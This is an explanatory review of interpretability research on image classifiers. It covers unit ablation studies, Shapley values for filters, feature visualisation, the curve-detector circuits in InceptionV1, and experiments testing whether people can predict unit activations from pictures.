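To find out what the units do, Bau and colleagues set each conv5_3 unit to zero in turn, without retraining the network, and measured the damage to every class separately. Their measure for a single class is the accuracy with which the network tells that class from all the others, on a balanced test where guessing gives 50%. The four units whose removal did the most damage to "ski resort" match snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing larger groups of units gave these results:

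| Units removed from conv5_3 | Accuracy on "ski resort" (chance 50%) | Accuracy over all classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Without the 20 units, the network can barely recognise a ski resort but is almost as good as before at recognising other scenes. It still recognises ski resorts when only those 20 units are kept, but hardly anything else. The other classes follow the same pattern. On average, removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0%, while keeping only those 20 left it 3.6 points below the full network's accuracy.

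These results resemble those of Leino and colleagues, who built class experts from influential units, but are more trustworthy because Bau and colleagues ranked the units on training photographs and tested the removals on different ones. Their test is also balanced, so a network that called every photograph a ski resort would score no better than chance.

The removals show that the classifier relies on these units, but the names "snow" and "mountain" come from the separate overlap measurement. A unit that responded to any large white area could overlap with snow and also help the classifier recognise ski resorts. One could check this by removing the snow from the photograph instead of the unit from the network.

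Adversarial attacks, which alter an image too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier mislabel it, offer some indirect evidence that the network recognises scenes using these units. Bau and colleagues used one to make the network classify a photograph of a ski resort as a bedroom. The activations of the snow, mountain, house and tree units fell, while those of the bed, head and sofa units rose in places where the photograph showed no such things. Over 1,000 attacked photographs, the units that changed most were those most important to the original class and the false one. The attack also shows that a "bed" unit can be highly active when there is no bed in the image.

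### Whether selective units matter more

Two years earlier, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, had cast doubt on the importance of units that respond mainly to one class. They calculated a selectivity index for each unit,

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's mean activation on the class that activates it most and μ_rest is its mean activation on the other classes. A unit with means of 6 and 2 has a selectivity of 4/8 = 0.5. They then ablated the units one at a time and measured how much the network's loss, the error that training minimises, increased over the whole test set.

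In a network for handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity hardly correlated with the damage from removing it (0.095). In a network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was negative (−0.428), mostly because of the early layers. In an ImageNet network, selective channels were no more important than others. Morcos and colleagues warned that analysing highly selective units, or visualising them by activation maximisation, may be misleading.

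Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the ablations but measured accuracy on each class separately. In an AlexNet trained on scenes, one unit responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on "youth hostel" by 23 points and on "bedroom" by 15. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on "waterfall" by 50 points. For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Such losses are hard to see in overall accuracy because it averages over 365 classes, so a drop of 23 points in one class changes it by only 0.06 points.

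Zhou and colleagues found that removing highly selective units reduced overall accuracy less than removing other units, as Morcos and colleagues had reported, but reduced accuracy more for the worst-affected class. The two results are compatible because the first measures accuracy across all classes and the second measures accuracy on a single class.

Looking only at the class that loses the most accuracy can be misleading, because among 365 classes, one is likely to lose several points by chance whichever unit is removed. But when Zhou and colleagues removed random mixtures of units instead of single units, the largest loss for any class was smaller. They also trained a simple classifier to predict which class would lose the most accuracy when a unit was removed, using properties such as the unit's selectivity. It was right for 38 to 39% of the units in two networks not used to train it,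 compared with about 0.3% for random guessing.

Averaging over classes explains the ImageNet result of Morcos and colleagues better than it explains their other two results. With ten classes, a loss of 50 points in one class lowers overall accuracy by 5 points, which is easy to notice. In the early layers of the CIFAR-10 network, the least selective channels may be the most important, if they respond to edges and colours that the network needs for every class.

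A unit can also respond to one kind of object without being selective for one class. Snow appears in many scenes, so a unit that detected snow perfectly would have a modest selectivity index. Bau and colleagues found that the units ranked among the four most important for many classes matched concepts best. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that they had not measured selectivity for features such as snow, and that their results might not extend to that kind of selectivity.

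Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, had a more basic objection to ablation. It tests a network that learned its weights with the unit in place, so it can't reveal whether the network needed to develop selective units at all. They trained new networks with an extra term in the loss:

loss = classification error − α × mean selectivity

A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. For ResNet18, a classifier with 18 layers, trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, they report:

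| Training | Mean selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (α = 0) | 0.35 | 51.6% |
| Moderate penalty (α = −1) | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| Stronger penalty (α = −3) | 0.12 | about the same as ordinary |

Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength tested, down to about 25%. On CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity almost to zero lowered accuracy by about 2 points.

Selectivity might have shifted from single units to combinations of units, where the penalty does not apply. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched each layer for the weighted combinations with the highest selectivity. These combinations also became less selective as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers. So class information remained available in combinations of units near the output, where Bau and colleagues found most of their object units.

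These experiments show that a classifier can work with little class selectivity. They are consistent with the bed unit result, since an ordinary network that has developed such a unit still gets worse at recognising bedrooms when the unit is removed. The new networks may also have had units for beds or snow, because the penalty only discouraged selectivity for the classes themselves. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) adds that selectivity seems to matter for learning in the early epochs (the first passes through the training data), which Leavitt and Morcos had not examined separately.

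Researchers still disagree about how much single units reveal about a network. Leavitt and Morcos want the field to concentrate on properties spread over many units, while Bau and colleagues regard single units as useful parts of an explanation. But the ski-resort result is also about a group of units, since removing four still left accuracy on that class well above chance.

### Replacing an activation with zero or with its mean

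Zhou, Morcos, Bau and their colleagues all removed units by setting their activations to zero, a value that some units never produce. Suppose a unit's activation is between 9 and 11 on every photograph, and its outgoing weight is 1. The next layer learned its weights while receiving an input of about 10 from this unit. Setting the unit to zero changes that input by about 10, although it differs by at most 2 between any two photographs. Most of the damage may then come from losing the constant part of the input, which carries no information about the photograph. Replacing the activation with its mean of 10 removes the information but keeps the constant part.

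The mean can also be an unusual value. A unit that outputs 0 on nine photographs out of ten and 10 on the tenth has a mean of 1, which it never outputs. Replacing its output with the mean therefore sends a faint signal to the next layer on photographs where the unit would normally send none.

Morcos and colleagues compared replacing channels with zero and with their mean, removing more and more channels from CIFAR-10 networks. Zero did significantly less damage, so they used it everywhere else. One likely reason is that many channels output zero most of the time after a ReLU. Ghorbani and Zou (2020) chose the mean in *Neuron Shapley*, arguing that zeros change the average signal that the next layer receives, although they still call replacing a filter with its mean "zeroing out". Neither choice suits every unit, and a unit's effect is more credible if it appears with both.

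Setting a snow unit to zero is probably reasonable, because the unit behaves similarly on a photograph without snow. But no photograph would set 492 units to zero at once. If the network had failed to recognise ski resorts in this unnatural state, it would have been hard to say why. Because it still recognised them, the result is stronger evidence than a failure would have been.

### Redundant units and Shapley values

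Suppose two units both respond to snow and the classifier needs only one of them. Removing either one alone has no effect, so a ranking by individual ablation puts both at the bottom, although removing both would severely impair the classifier. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that different units represent some features redundantly, which made the tested network robust to damage. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) cites an experiment by Amjad, Liu and Geiger in which removing single units reproduced the result of Morcos and colleagues, but removing several at once suggested that selectivity is mildly beneficial.

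Bau and colleagues ranked units by removing them one at a time, so they may have overlooked such pairs. Still, removing the top 20 units reduced accuracy on most classes to near chance. Accuracy would have fallen less if the remaining 492 units had contained good substitutes.

The Shapley value, a way of dividing a team's winnings among its players, takes redundancy into account. Let V(S) be the network's accuracy when only the units in the set S are working. The value of unit i in a network of n units is

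φᵢ = (1/n) Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|), with the sum over all sets S that don't contain i.

There are C(n − 1, |S|) such sets of the same size as S, so the formula averages the gain from adding unit i, first over the sets of each size and then over the sizes. For the two snow units, let V be 1 if at least one is working and 0 otherwise. Adding either unit to the empty set raises V by 1, and adding it to the other unit leaves V unchanged, so each has a value of 1/2.

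Now suppose the classifier needs both units. Adding one unit to the empty set improves performance by 0, and adding it to the other unit improves performance by 1, so each Shapley value is again 1/2. The Shapley values are therefore the same whether the units can replace each other or depend on each other. Individual ablation distinguishes these cases, because removing one unit has no effect if the other can replace it, but reduces performance to 0 if both are needed. It makes sense to use both measures.

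Ghorbani and Zou justify the formula with axioms. It is the only way to divide the network's performance among its units that gives nothing to a unit that never makes a difference, gives equal shares to interchangeable units, and adds up correctly when several measures of performance are combined. They applied it to Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier with 17,216 filters. That makes 2 to the power of 17,216 sets, far too many to test, so they estimate the values in three steps:

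1. Put all the filters in random order and remove them one by one. Credit each filter with the accuracy lost when it goes, and average over many random orders.
2. Stop once accuracy falls below a set level, and treat the remaining filters' contributions in that order as zero.
3. Keep a confidence interval for every filter, and take further samples only for filters whose interval still includes the 100th-largest value. This saves effort on filters that are clearly inside or outside the top 100.

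On a smaller network, stopping early and sampling selectively each reduced the work about tenfold. The values from selective sampling stayed close to those from plain random sampling.

The tenfold saving from stopping early also suggests that redundant filters get far less than half the usual credit in a real network. Suppose the network fails once a random tenth of its filters are removed. A filter with no substitute gets credit if it is in that first tenth, which happens in 10% of the orders. A filter with one substitute gets credit only if both are in the first tenth and the substitute is removed first, which happens in 0.5% of the orders. Neuron Shapley should therefore be much better at finding filters without substitutes than redundant ones.

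Ranking filters by Shapley value finds ones that matter. Removing the 10 filters with the highest values lowered the accuracy of Inception-v3 from 74% to 38%, and removing 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters did not change accuracy. Ranking by conductance instead required removing about twice as many filters to bring accuracy down to chance.

Bau and colleagues also removed 20 units, and overall accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. But they chose units in a late layer for their importance to one class, whereas Ghorbani and Zou chose filters from the whole network for their importance to all classes. Many of those filters are in early layers, where damage affects every later layer. The two studies also used different networks and replacement values.

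For individual classes, Ghorbani and Zou set V to the share of the class's images that the network recognises, and left out the filters that mattered most to overall accuracy. In all four classes they tested, accuracy fell faster when they removed filters in order of Shapley value than in order of the effect of ablating each filter alone. For "carousel", removing 20 filters by Shapley value reduced accuracy to 8%, compared with 40% when they chose the filters by conductance.

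Filters can also have negative Shapley values, which means they make performance worse. Ghorbani and Zou looked for such filters in a network that classifies faces as male or female and was much less accurate on Black women. Removing the filters with the most negative values raised the network's accuracy on Black women from 54.7% to 81.9%, while its performance on the original test images fell only slightly.

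For each top-ranked filter, they then showed the five photographs that activated it most and the five that activated it least, together with synthetic images made by Deep Dream, a form of activation maximisation that shifts and blurs the image slightly at each step. In early layers, the filters that mattered most to overall accuracy seemed to respond to white rather than black, or to vertical stripes rather than smooth surfaces. In later layers, they seemed to respond to how colourful or crowded a photograph was. These descriptions may be correct, but they explain little about how the network tells one class from another.

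The pictures for single classes are more informative. One of the top filters for "zebra" appears to respond to diagonal stripes. One for "dumbbell" appears to respond to the dumbbell's shape, and another to people with bare arms, probably because photographs of dumbbells often include the person lifting them. Ghorbani and Zou wrote these descriptions from the pictures and did not test whether the second dumbbell filter responds to arms or to skin in general.

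## Synthetic images and the wiring of curve detectors in InceptionV1

The Deep Dream pictures that Ghorbani and Zou made of their filters depend partly on settings unrelated to the filters, such as how far the image moves at each step. Such settings are hard to avoid, because plain activation maximisation produces mostly noise. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) compares the available ways to reduce this noise on InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier also known as GoogLeNet, whose nine main layers run from mixed3a to mixed5b. Olah and Schubert later joined a study of ten units in layer mixed3b that seem to detect curves. The study uses synthetic pictures as only one of seven kinds of evidence about these units.

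### From noise to readable pictures

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert think this noise is closely related to the patterns used in adversarial attacks, but they don't fully understand why it forms. Pooling and filters that move more than one pixel at a time seem to be part of the cause. Both make the gradient larger at some pixels than at their neighbours, in a checkerboard pattern.

A frequency penalty lowers an image's score for differences between neighbouring pixels. If the penalty is the sum of the squared differences, a row of four pixels with the values 0, 1, 0, 1 has a penalty of 3, a sharp edge with the values 0, 0, 1, 1 has a penalty of 1, and a gradual ramp from 0 to 1 has a penalty of only 1/3. The penalty suppresses noise, but it also lowers the score of a sharp edge more than that of a ramp, so the image produced for a unit that responds to sharp edges may be blurred. Blurring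 the image after every step has much the same effect. A bilateral filter, which blurs an image but preserves its edges, is slightly better.

With random transformations, the program shifts, rotates and rescales the image by small random amounts before each step, so that only patterns that excite the unit despite these changes can build up. Stripes one pixel wide become their own negative when shifted by one pixel, so the next step undoes what the last one gained. For most of their pictures, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and size changes of up to 5%, over 2,560 steps. A picture made this way will not show a pattern if rotating that pattern by 2 degrees makes the unit's activation collapse.

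The third change is to optimise in a Fourier basis. The program treats the image as a sum of waves, from coarse to fine, and adjusts the strength of each wave instead of the value of each pixel. Coarse waves are much stronger than fine ones in photographs, so the program scales each wave accordingly. It adjusts a number u for each wave and sets the wave's strength to x = s × u, where s is the wave's typical strength in photographs. One step of plain gradient ascent then changes x by s² times as much as it would without the scaling. If s is 1 for a coarse wave and 0.1 for a fine one, and both have the same gradient with respect to x, the coarse wave changes 100 times as fast. The program treats colours similarly, using the correlations between colours in the training photographs.

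This method doesn't rule out any image or change which image is best, but there are many local peaks, and the program may reach a different one. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert could not tell whether the method only speeds up the search or also changes the result. If it does change the result, some of the pictures' natural look comes from the statistics of photographs and not from the unit. The problem is worse with a learned prior, where a second network trained on photographs generates the image. These pictures are the most realistic, but it may be unclear which details come from the unit and which from the second network.

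All these methods usually give one picture per unit, although several different things may excite it. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert therefore optimised several images together and added a diversity term, which rewards them for differing from one another. For each image they computed

Gᵢⱼ = Σ aᵢ aⱼ, with the sum over all positions,

where aᵢ and aⱼ are the activations of channels i and j at the same position. The resulting table records which channels are active together, but not where in the image. The diversity term lowers the score when two images have similar tables.

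One unit in mixed4a shows the benefit of diverse pictures. Its single picture had eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. Some of the diverse pictures had no eyes, which suggested fur instead. Photographs from the dataset broadly confirmed this, and one showed a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur. But requiring the pictures to differ can also add eyes or other details unrelated to the unit. For a unit that responds to balls, the diverse pictures showed several kinds of ball but didn't cleanly separate footballs from golf or tennis balls.

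Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote that feature visualisation by itself "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding". They saw it as one tool to be combined with others.

### Pictures as names

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah and Satyanarayan, 2018) labels units with their synthetic pictures and scales each picture by the unit's attribution to a class, so a reader can see what excites a unit and how much it contributes. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, his slides for a 2020 tutorial, Olah compares these pictures to variable names in a computer program. His example is unit 4b:409, which is active on photographs of dogs. The photographs don't show whether it responds to snouts or to a kind of fur found only on heads. Its synthetic picture contains a snout, eyes and fur, arranged roughly as on a head.

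Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019), in *SUMMIT*, wanted such a display for whole classes instead of single photographs. They ran the 1.2 million ImageNet photographs through InceptionV1 and summarised the results in four steps:

1. For each photograph, take the maximum of every channel in a layer. List the most active channels, starting from the top, until they account for 3% of the layer's total.
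2. For each class, count the photographs on which a channel makes this list.
3. For each channel, find the five channels in the layer below that contribute most to it on a photograph. To do so, apply the channel's filter to each lower channel separately and compare the maxima of the resulting maps. Count these connections over the class as well.
4. Use Personalized PageRank, a method for ranking the nodes of a network by their connections, to choose the channels to display.

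The display shows each chosen channel as its synthetic picture. A picture's size reflects the count from step 2, and the thickness of a line between two pictures reflects the count from step 3. In mixed5a, "strawberry" has a few large pictures and "drum" has many small ones. Hohman and colleagues take this as a sign that the model must combine several detectors to recognise a drum.

The display for the tench, a yellow-brown fish, includes a channel whose picture seems to show hands holding a fish. Hohman and colleagues conclude that the tench prediction depends on this feature, but the counts are weak evidence for that conclusion. Step 2 measures only activation, which had almost no correlation with the effect of ablation in Dhamdhere and colleagues' experiment. Step 3 multiplies activations by weights, but only between adjacent layers, and it never reaches the logit for "tench". Because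 it takes maxima, it also tends to miss channels that lower another channel's activation. If many photographs of tench show an angler, a channel that responds to hands will get a large picture whether or not the classifier uses it. Ablating the channel, or painting out the hands, would test the claim directly.

### Ten units in mixed3b

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) tried to establish beyond doubt what each of the ten curve units in mixed3b detects, which neither tool was designed to do. They chose curves as an intermediate case, because researchers widely accept that networks contain edge detectors but disagree about detectors for more complex things. Curves are also easy to draw, and only a few layers separate these units from the pixels. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) summarise the evidence and describe the units as responding to curves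 with a radius of around 60 pixels, each unit at a different orientation.

Cammarata and colleagues wanted to show that curves themselves activate the curve units, that each unit responds to curves of many sizes and colours and has no important second function, and that the ten units together cover all orientations. These claims go beyond the easily shown fact that a strongly activated curve unit usually has a curve in its receptive field.

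Synthetic images optimised to activate the curve detectors always showed curves, even with a diversity term. This is evidence against the detectors responding to something that merely accompanies curves in photographs. For example, clocks appear in many of the photographs that most strongly activate unit 3b:379, but activation maximisation does not produce clocks. The consistent curves also make it unlikely that a detector responds about equally to two unrelated things. Activation maximisation can't rule out a second kind of image that activates a detector only weakly, because it searches for the maximum.

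Cammarata and colleagues used photographs to study weaker activations. Before the ReLU, the average value of 3b:379 is about −200, and only 11% of cases are positive. Cammarata took more than 800 images, in equal numbers from each range of activation, and sorted them by hand without seeing the activations. The categories were curves, imperfect curves, curves in the wrong orientation and images without a curve. At high activations nearly all were curves, but at low activations many had no visible curve. Low activations are also far more common than high ones.

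Gale and colleagues used the same kind of imbalance to argue that a butterfly unit was not a butterfly detector. Cammarata and colleagues answer that a strong activation has more effect on the next layer than a weak one, so they weight each image by its activation. If a unit has an activation of 10 on each of a hundred images and 500 on one other, that image supplies a third of the total. With this weighting, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the activation of 3b:379.

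Cammarata and colleagues attribute the remaining 45% to noise and labelling errors, because they found faint curves in many of the images when they looked more closely. To find them, they multiplied the activation of each unit in the layer below, mixed3a, by its weight to 3b:379, and then made a synthetic picture of the units with the largest products. They call 3b:379 a superhuman curve detector in these cases. But mixed3a also contains line and curve detectors, so a picture made from its units might well show curves anyway. Having a second person label the same photographs would have been a more independent check.

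Drawings provide such a check for some of the claims, because they contain no clocks or wheels. Cammarata and colleagues drew arcs and varied their orientation and curvature. Arcs that resembled the unit's synthetic picture raised its activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. Filling in the shape or changing its colour made little difference, so the unit is not responding only to one texture or colour. Its response also stayed strong over a wide range of radii.

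A unit might respond in this way to any shape with an edge in the right direction, so Cammarata and colleagues also drew angles. The unit was active at two sets of orientations, one for each side of the angle. The response was strongest where the two sets met, at the angle most like the preferred curve, and rounding the corner strengthened the response. Straight edges activated the unit only weakly, in a narrow range of orientations. The simplest explanation for all these results is that the unit responds to curves and partly to anything close to a curve.

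In the drawings, changes in orientation or curvature too small for a person to notice could shift the activation by several standard deviations, a weakness that the synthetic pictures had not shown. Cammarata and colleagues call the detectors fragile and expect changes to individual pixels to have even worse effects.

The joint tuning experiment rotated photographs that activated one unit and recorded the responses of all ten. As the activation of the first unit fell, that of the next one rose. Ten units that each responded to a different curved object would not show this pattern. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues write that the units together cover the full circle of orientations, which overstates the coverage of the ten units themselves. Cammarata and colleagues report two large gaps and some smaller ones, which units with two preferred orientations help to fill. *The Missing Curve Detectors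 of InceptionV1* (2024) examined these gaps with sparse autoencoders, which separate features that several units share.

### Reading the weights

The remaining evidence comes from the connections between units. Before its ReLU, the value of a curve unit is approximately

z = b + Σ wᵢₚ aᵢₚ

where b is a constant, aᵢₚ is the activation of channel i in mixed3a at position p, and wᵢₚ is the weight on it. The positions form a 5 × 5 grid. If one of these activations falls by 3 and its weight is 0.5, z falls by 1.5. The weights thus give the result of an intervention without anyone having to perform it, and they give it for every photograph at once.

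Olah and colleagues looked at the weights from the simpler curve detectors in mixed3a. When the earlier and later units have similar orientations, the positive weights lie along an arc of the grid, so the later unit's activation rises when short pieces of curve line up along a longer curve. When the two units have opposite orientations, the weights along the arc are negative. The pattern rotates with the preferred orientation but is otherwise the same for all ten units.

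This makes an important second function less likely, since it would need strong weights of its own, and Olah and colleagues saw no sign of such a function. But they do not know what many of the smaller weights do. A hundred weights of 0.02 on units with an activation of 1 add 2 to the total, as much as a single weight of 2 would. Interpreting the weights also depends on having named the units in mixed3a correctly, and some of the evidence for those names also comes from synthetic images.

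The formula is only approximate because the network first compresses the channels of mixed3a into a smaller number and applies a ReLU to them. Olah and colleagues leave out this ReLU and multiply the weights on either side of it. If one channel adds 1 to a compressed value and another subtracts 2, the formula includes a contribution from −1 to the later unit, but in the network the ReLU changes that value to 0. The multiplied weights are a good guide to the circuit's design, but an experiment on the network is better evidence for the size of an effect.

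The connections to later layers are also evidence. Olah and colleagues found that the curve units feed into units for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature, with weights arranged as one would expect. This shows that the network doesn't ignore the curve units, but not how much any class score depends on curves. Olah reports a test of how classification depends on another unit, in which removing a detector for right-facing heads and necks caused the network to misclassify animals that faced right.

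In the most demanding test, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues rebuilt the detectors from scratch, writing the weights by hand instead of training them (*Curve Circuits*, 2021). According to Olah's slides, a small Python program filled in the weights of hundreds of units over five layers. Edge detectors feed into simple line detectors, which feed into better line detectors and early curve detectors, and these feed into the final curve units. In his summary for the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah puts the number of weights at around 50,000 and notes that one researcher set them without looking at the original network. He estimates that there was about 50 times less to understand because so many units are rotated copies of one another.

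On drawn curves, the artificial units responded approximately like the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations but, as Shah points out, they were less robust to colour and texture. The result supports the account of the weights by showing that the proposed mechanism is sufficient to detect curves, but it doesn't show that the original units do nothing else. Drawn curves are also the easiest test for a circuit designed to detect curves, and the missing robustness is part of what makes the natural units useful on photographs. *Image Model Interpretability*, a list of open research problems, includes the questions of whether a hand-written version can handle colour and how much of the network's performance it can recover.

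### Beyond curves

One objection is that curve detectors are unusually clean. Researchers chose them partly because they are easy to study, and *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* calls the early layers as a whole particularly easy. Olah estimated in 2020 that his team understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 units quite well, with about 80% coverage in the early layers. He added that nobody fully understood any non-trivial network.

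Units become harder to interpret in the next layer, mixed4a. One looks like a detector for upward curves but also responds at two other angles, which is puzzling until one sees that the photographs that activate it show the tops of cups and pans. Cammarata and colleagues say it is a matter of judgement whether to call it a curve detector or a cup detector. Other units respond to unrelated subjects, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars.

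Even the ten curve units are not fully explained, although Cammarata and colleagues spent months on them after expecting to spend a week. Short lines at right angles to the curve, like the teeth of a comb, raise the units' activation slightly. The researchers consider several explanations, none clearly better than the others. This response may help the network recognise real objects, such as wheels with spokes and clocks with marks around the rim, or it may be a side effect of a convenient way to build the circuit.

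They do not think every unit needs that much work. They consider synthetic pictures and dataset photographs together strong evidence of what a unit does, and they say they understood the basics of the curve units at first glance. This view is more convincing for the curve units than as a general rule. Later experiments confirmed the first impression of the curve units, but the first picture of the fur unit in mixed4a suggested dogs' heads.

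Olah and colleagues found similar curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet, which is some evidence that the approach works elsewhere, though they call it anecdotal. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes a family of units in InceptionV1 that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, probably because this pattern often occurs where an object meets a blurred background. Nobody had predicted these units, so the researchers cannot simply have found what they expected.

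Olah and colleagues traced a circuit for dogs' heads through four deeper layers. Separate units respond to heads facing left and heads facing right, each side inhibits the other, and a later unit responds to both. Suitable test images are much harder to draw for heads than for curves, although a 3D model can supply them. Weights are as easy to inspect in deep layers as in early ones, so Olah and colleagues expect to rely on them more in deep layers. But a deep unit has more layers beneath it whose units must be named correctly.

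Tracing circuits by hand takes too long for an entire network, so other researchers have tried to extract them automatically. In *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) break a network down into sparse subnetworks, using saliency scores to decide which parts to keep. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* applies pruning to whole categories in AlexNet and measures how well the remaining circuit can replace the original output unit. The median circuit needed only 5.0% of the connections to reach 85% of the unpruned score.

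The median circuit scored 188% of the unpruned baseline with 13.3% of the connections. The proposed explanation is that the full network has to use inhibition to settle competition between categories, and pruning removes the competitors. Leino and colleagues saw a similar rise in recall when they kept only the units that favoured a class, but false alarms also increased. Some pairs of category circuits shared less than 1% of their connections and others more than 99%. Pruning finds the connections that matter for a category but doesn't show what the units along them detect.

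## What people can predict from pictures of a unit

Cammarata and colleagues tested their account of the curve units on newly drawn curves, and experiments with volunteers apply a similar test to pictures of units in general. If a picture tells someone what excites a unit, that person should be able to predict the unit's response to a new image. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) expresses the value of an explanation as a difference:

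utility = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

The second term matters because people may guess well without any explanation. If they are right 67% of the time with pictures and 60% of the time without, the pictures add only 7 percentage points.

### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better Than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran what they believe was the first such experiment on hidden units. They used InceptionV1 and took the mean of a channel as the unit's activation. Participants saw nine reference images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it least. They then saw two new photographs, one from the top of the unit's activation range and one from the bottom, and chose which activated it strongly. The references were either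 ImageNet photographs or synthetic images made with the method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert.

The ten participants chose correctly 82 ± 4% of the time with synthetic images and 92 ± 2% with photographs (± two standard errors). Without references, they chose correctly close to 50% of the time. When they answered correctly, they were about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with synthetic images and were very confident much more often. Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs only as a simple baseline, and the result surprised them.

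A second experiment had 23 participants. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) then repeated the comparison online with 260 crowdworkers, using a subset of the units.

| Experiment | Photographs | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| First laboratory experiment | 92% | 82% |
| Second laboratory experiment | 91% | 72% |
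| Crowdworkers | 84% | 65% |

People predicted more accurately from photographs than from synthetic images in all three experiments. Accuracy with synthetic images varied considerably and was highest in the first experiment.

The second experiment also varied the number of reference images. With a single strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, accuracy was 73% for a photograph and about 65% for a synthetic image. More reference images improved accuracy, especially when they were photographs. People with experience of these networks did no better than lay people, and units that researchers had chosen as easy to interpret were not significantly easier than random ones.

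Photographs may have had an unfair advantage, because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that an explanation is meant to show how a unit behaves on natural images. That is reasonable, but a participant can succeed at this task without knowing what excites the unit. Someone who has seen nine photographs of dogs on grass can pick out a tenth without knowing whether the unit responds to the dogs or the grass. Synthetic images are supposed to resolve this kind of ambiguity, so a fair test of them has to show dogs and grass separately.

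### Hiding part of a photograph

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues showed participants two copies of the same photograph, each with a square patch in a different place, and asked which copy activated the unit more. In their introductory example, the photograph shows a bird and a dog, and the unit's synthetic images contain birdlike shapes, so a patch over the bird should lower the activation more than a patch over the dog.

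The researchers tested 18 randomly chosen units from nine layers of InceptionV1, using photographs that activated each unit very strongly. They made two copies of each photograph and placed a patch of 90 × 90 pixels, about 16% of the photograph, on each. On one copy they put the patch where it left the unit's activation as low as possible, and on the other where it left the activation as high as possible.

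They recruited 323 crowdworkers and analysed the answers of 50 people in each of five groups. Each group saw different references:

- nine synthetic images
- nine photographs
- five photographs and four synthetic images
- nine photographs, blurred except for the part that most excited the unit
- no references

Accuracy was 67 to 68% with synthetic images, 66 to 67% with each of the three alternatives, and 60% with no references. The differences between the four kinds of reference were not significant. By the formula above, synthetic images had a utility of 7 or 8 percentage points.

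The low scores were probably not due to carelessness, because two of the researchers answered all the questions themselves and did only 1 to 6 points better. Simple rules came close to the participants' accuracy without using any references. Always choosing the copy whose patch hid less of the main object gave 63%, as did always choosing the one whose patch covered the more uniform area. Participants without references probably used similar rules, which would explain why they did better than 50%.

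Accuracy varied widely between units, from very high on a few to clearly below chance on one. Participants tended to do better when the two copies differed more in activation. Some errors therefore came from trials in which the patches had similar effects, where better pictures would have helped little.

This experiment tests causal knowledge, because participants had to predict the effect of an intervention on the image. But it only tests knowledge of what excites the unit, since the correct answers would be the same if the unit had no connection to any class score. Testing whether people understand what a unit does to the output would require asking them, for example, which class score falls most when the unit is ablated.

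A square patch is also a crude intervention. It may cover only part of what excites the unit, or cover the bird's head together with the branch behind it. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed size and shape limit the precision of the test. A more exact intervention might have led to higher accuracy. Synthetic images showed no sign of an advantage with these patches, but they might have shown one with a more exact intervention, if they help people make finer distinctions than a large patch can test.

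Another possible reply is that all these experiments used one visualisation method. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a similar patch experiment that included a newer method and had 174 participants. The type of visualisation had a significant effect on accuracy, but the comparison included a control condition without pictures. The units also came from the output layer, where each unit stands for a named class such as "goldfish". Predicting how such a unit responds is a different problem from predicting how a hidden unit responds, because a hidden unit's role has no name in advance.

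### Larger networks and weaker activations

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, asked whether units become easier to understand as networks and datasets grow. One might expect this because a larger network has more units, and so less need to use one unit for several unrelated things, and because networks trained on more data tend to make decisions more like people's.

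They used the choice between two photographs again to test 767 units in nine networks, with about 30 people judging each unit. The networks ranged in size from GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about 1 million ImageNet photographs and others on 400 million images.

With photographs as references, people's accuracy was about 80% for all nine networks, and none did better than GoogLeNet, which was by then almost a decade old. Synthetic images were less helpful than photographs in every network where the researchers compared the two. They left vision transformers out of this comparison because there was no generally accepted way to make synthetic images for them. Training a ResNet-50 to resist adversarial attacks made its synthetic images more helpful, but photographs were still much better.

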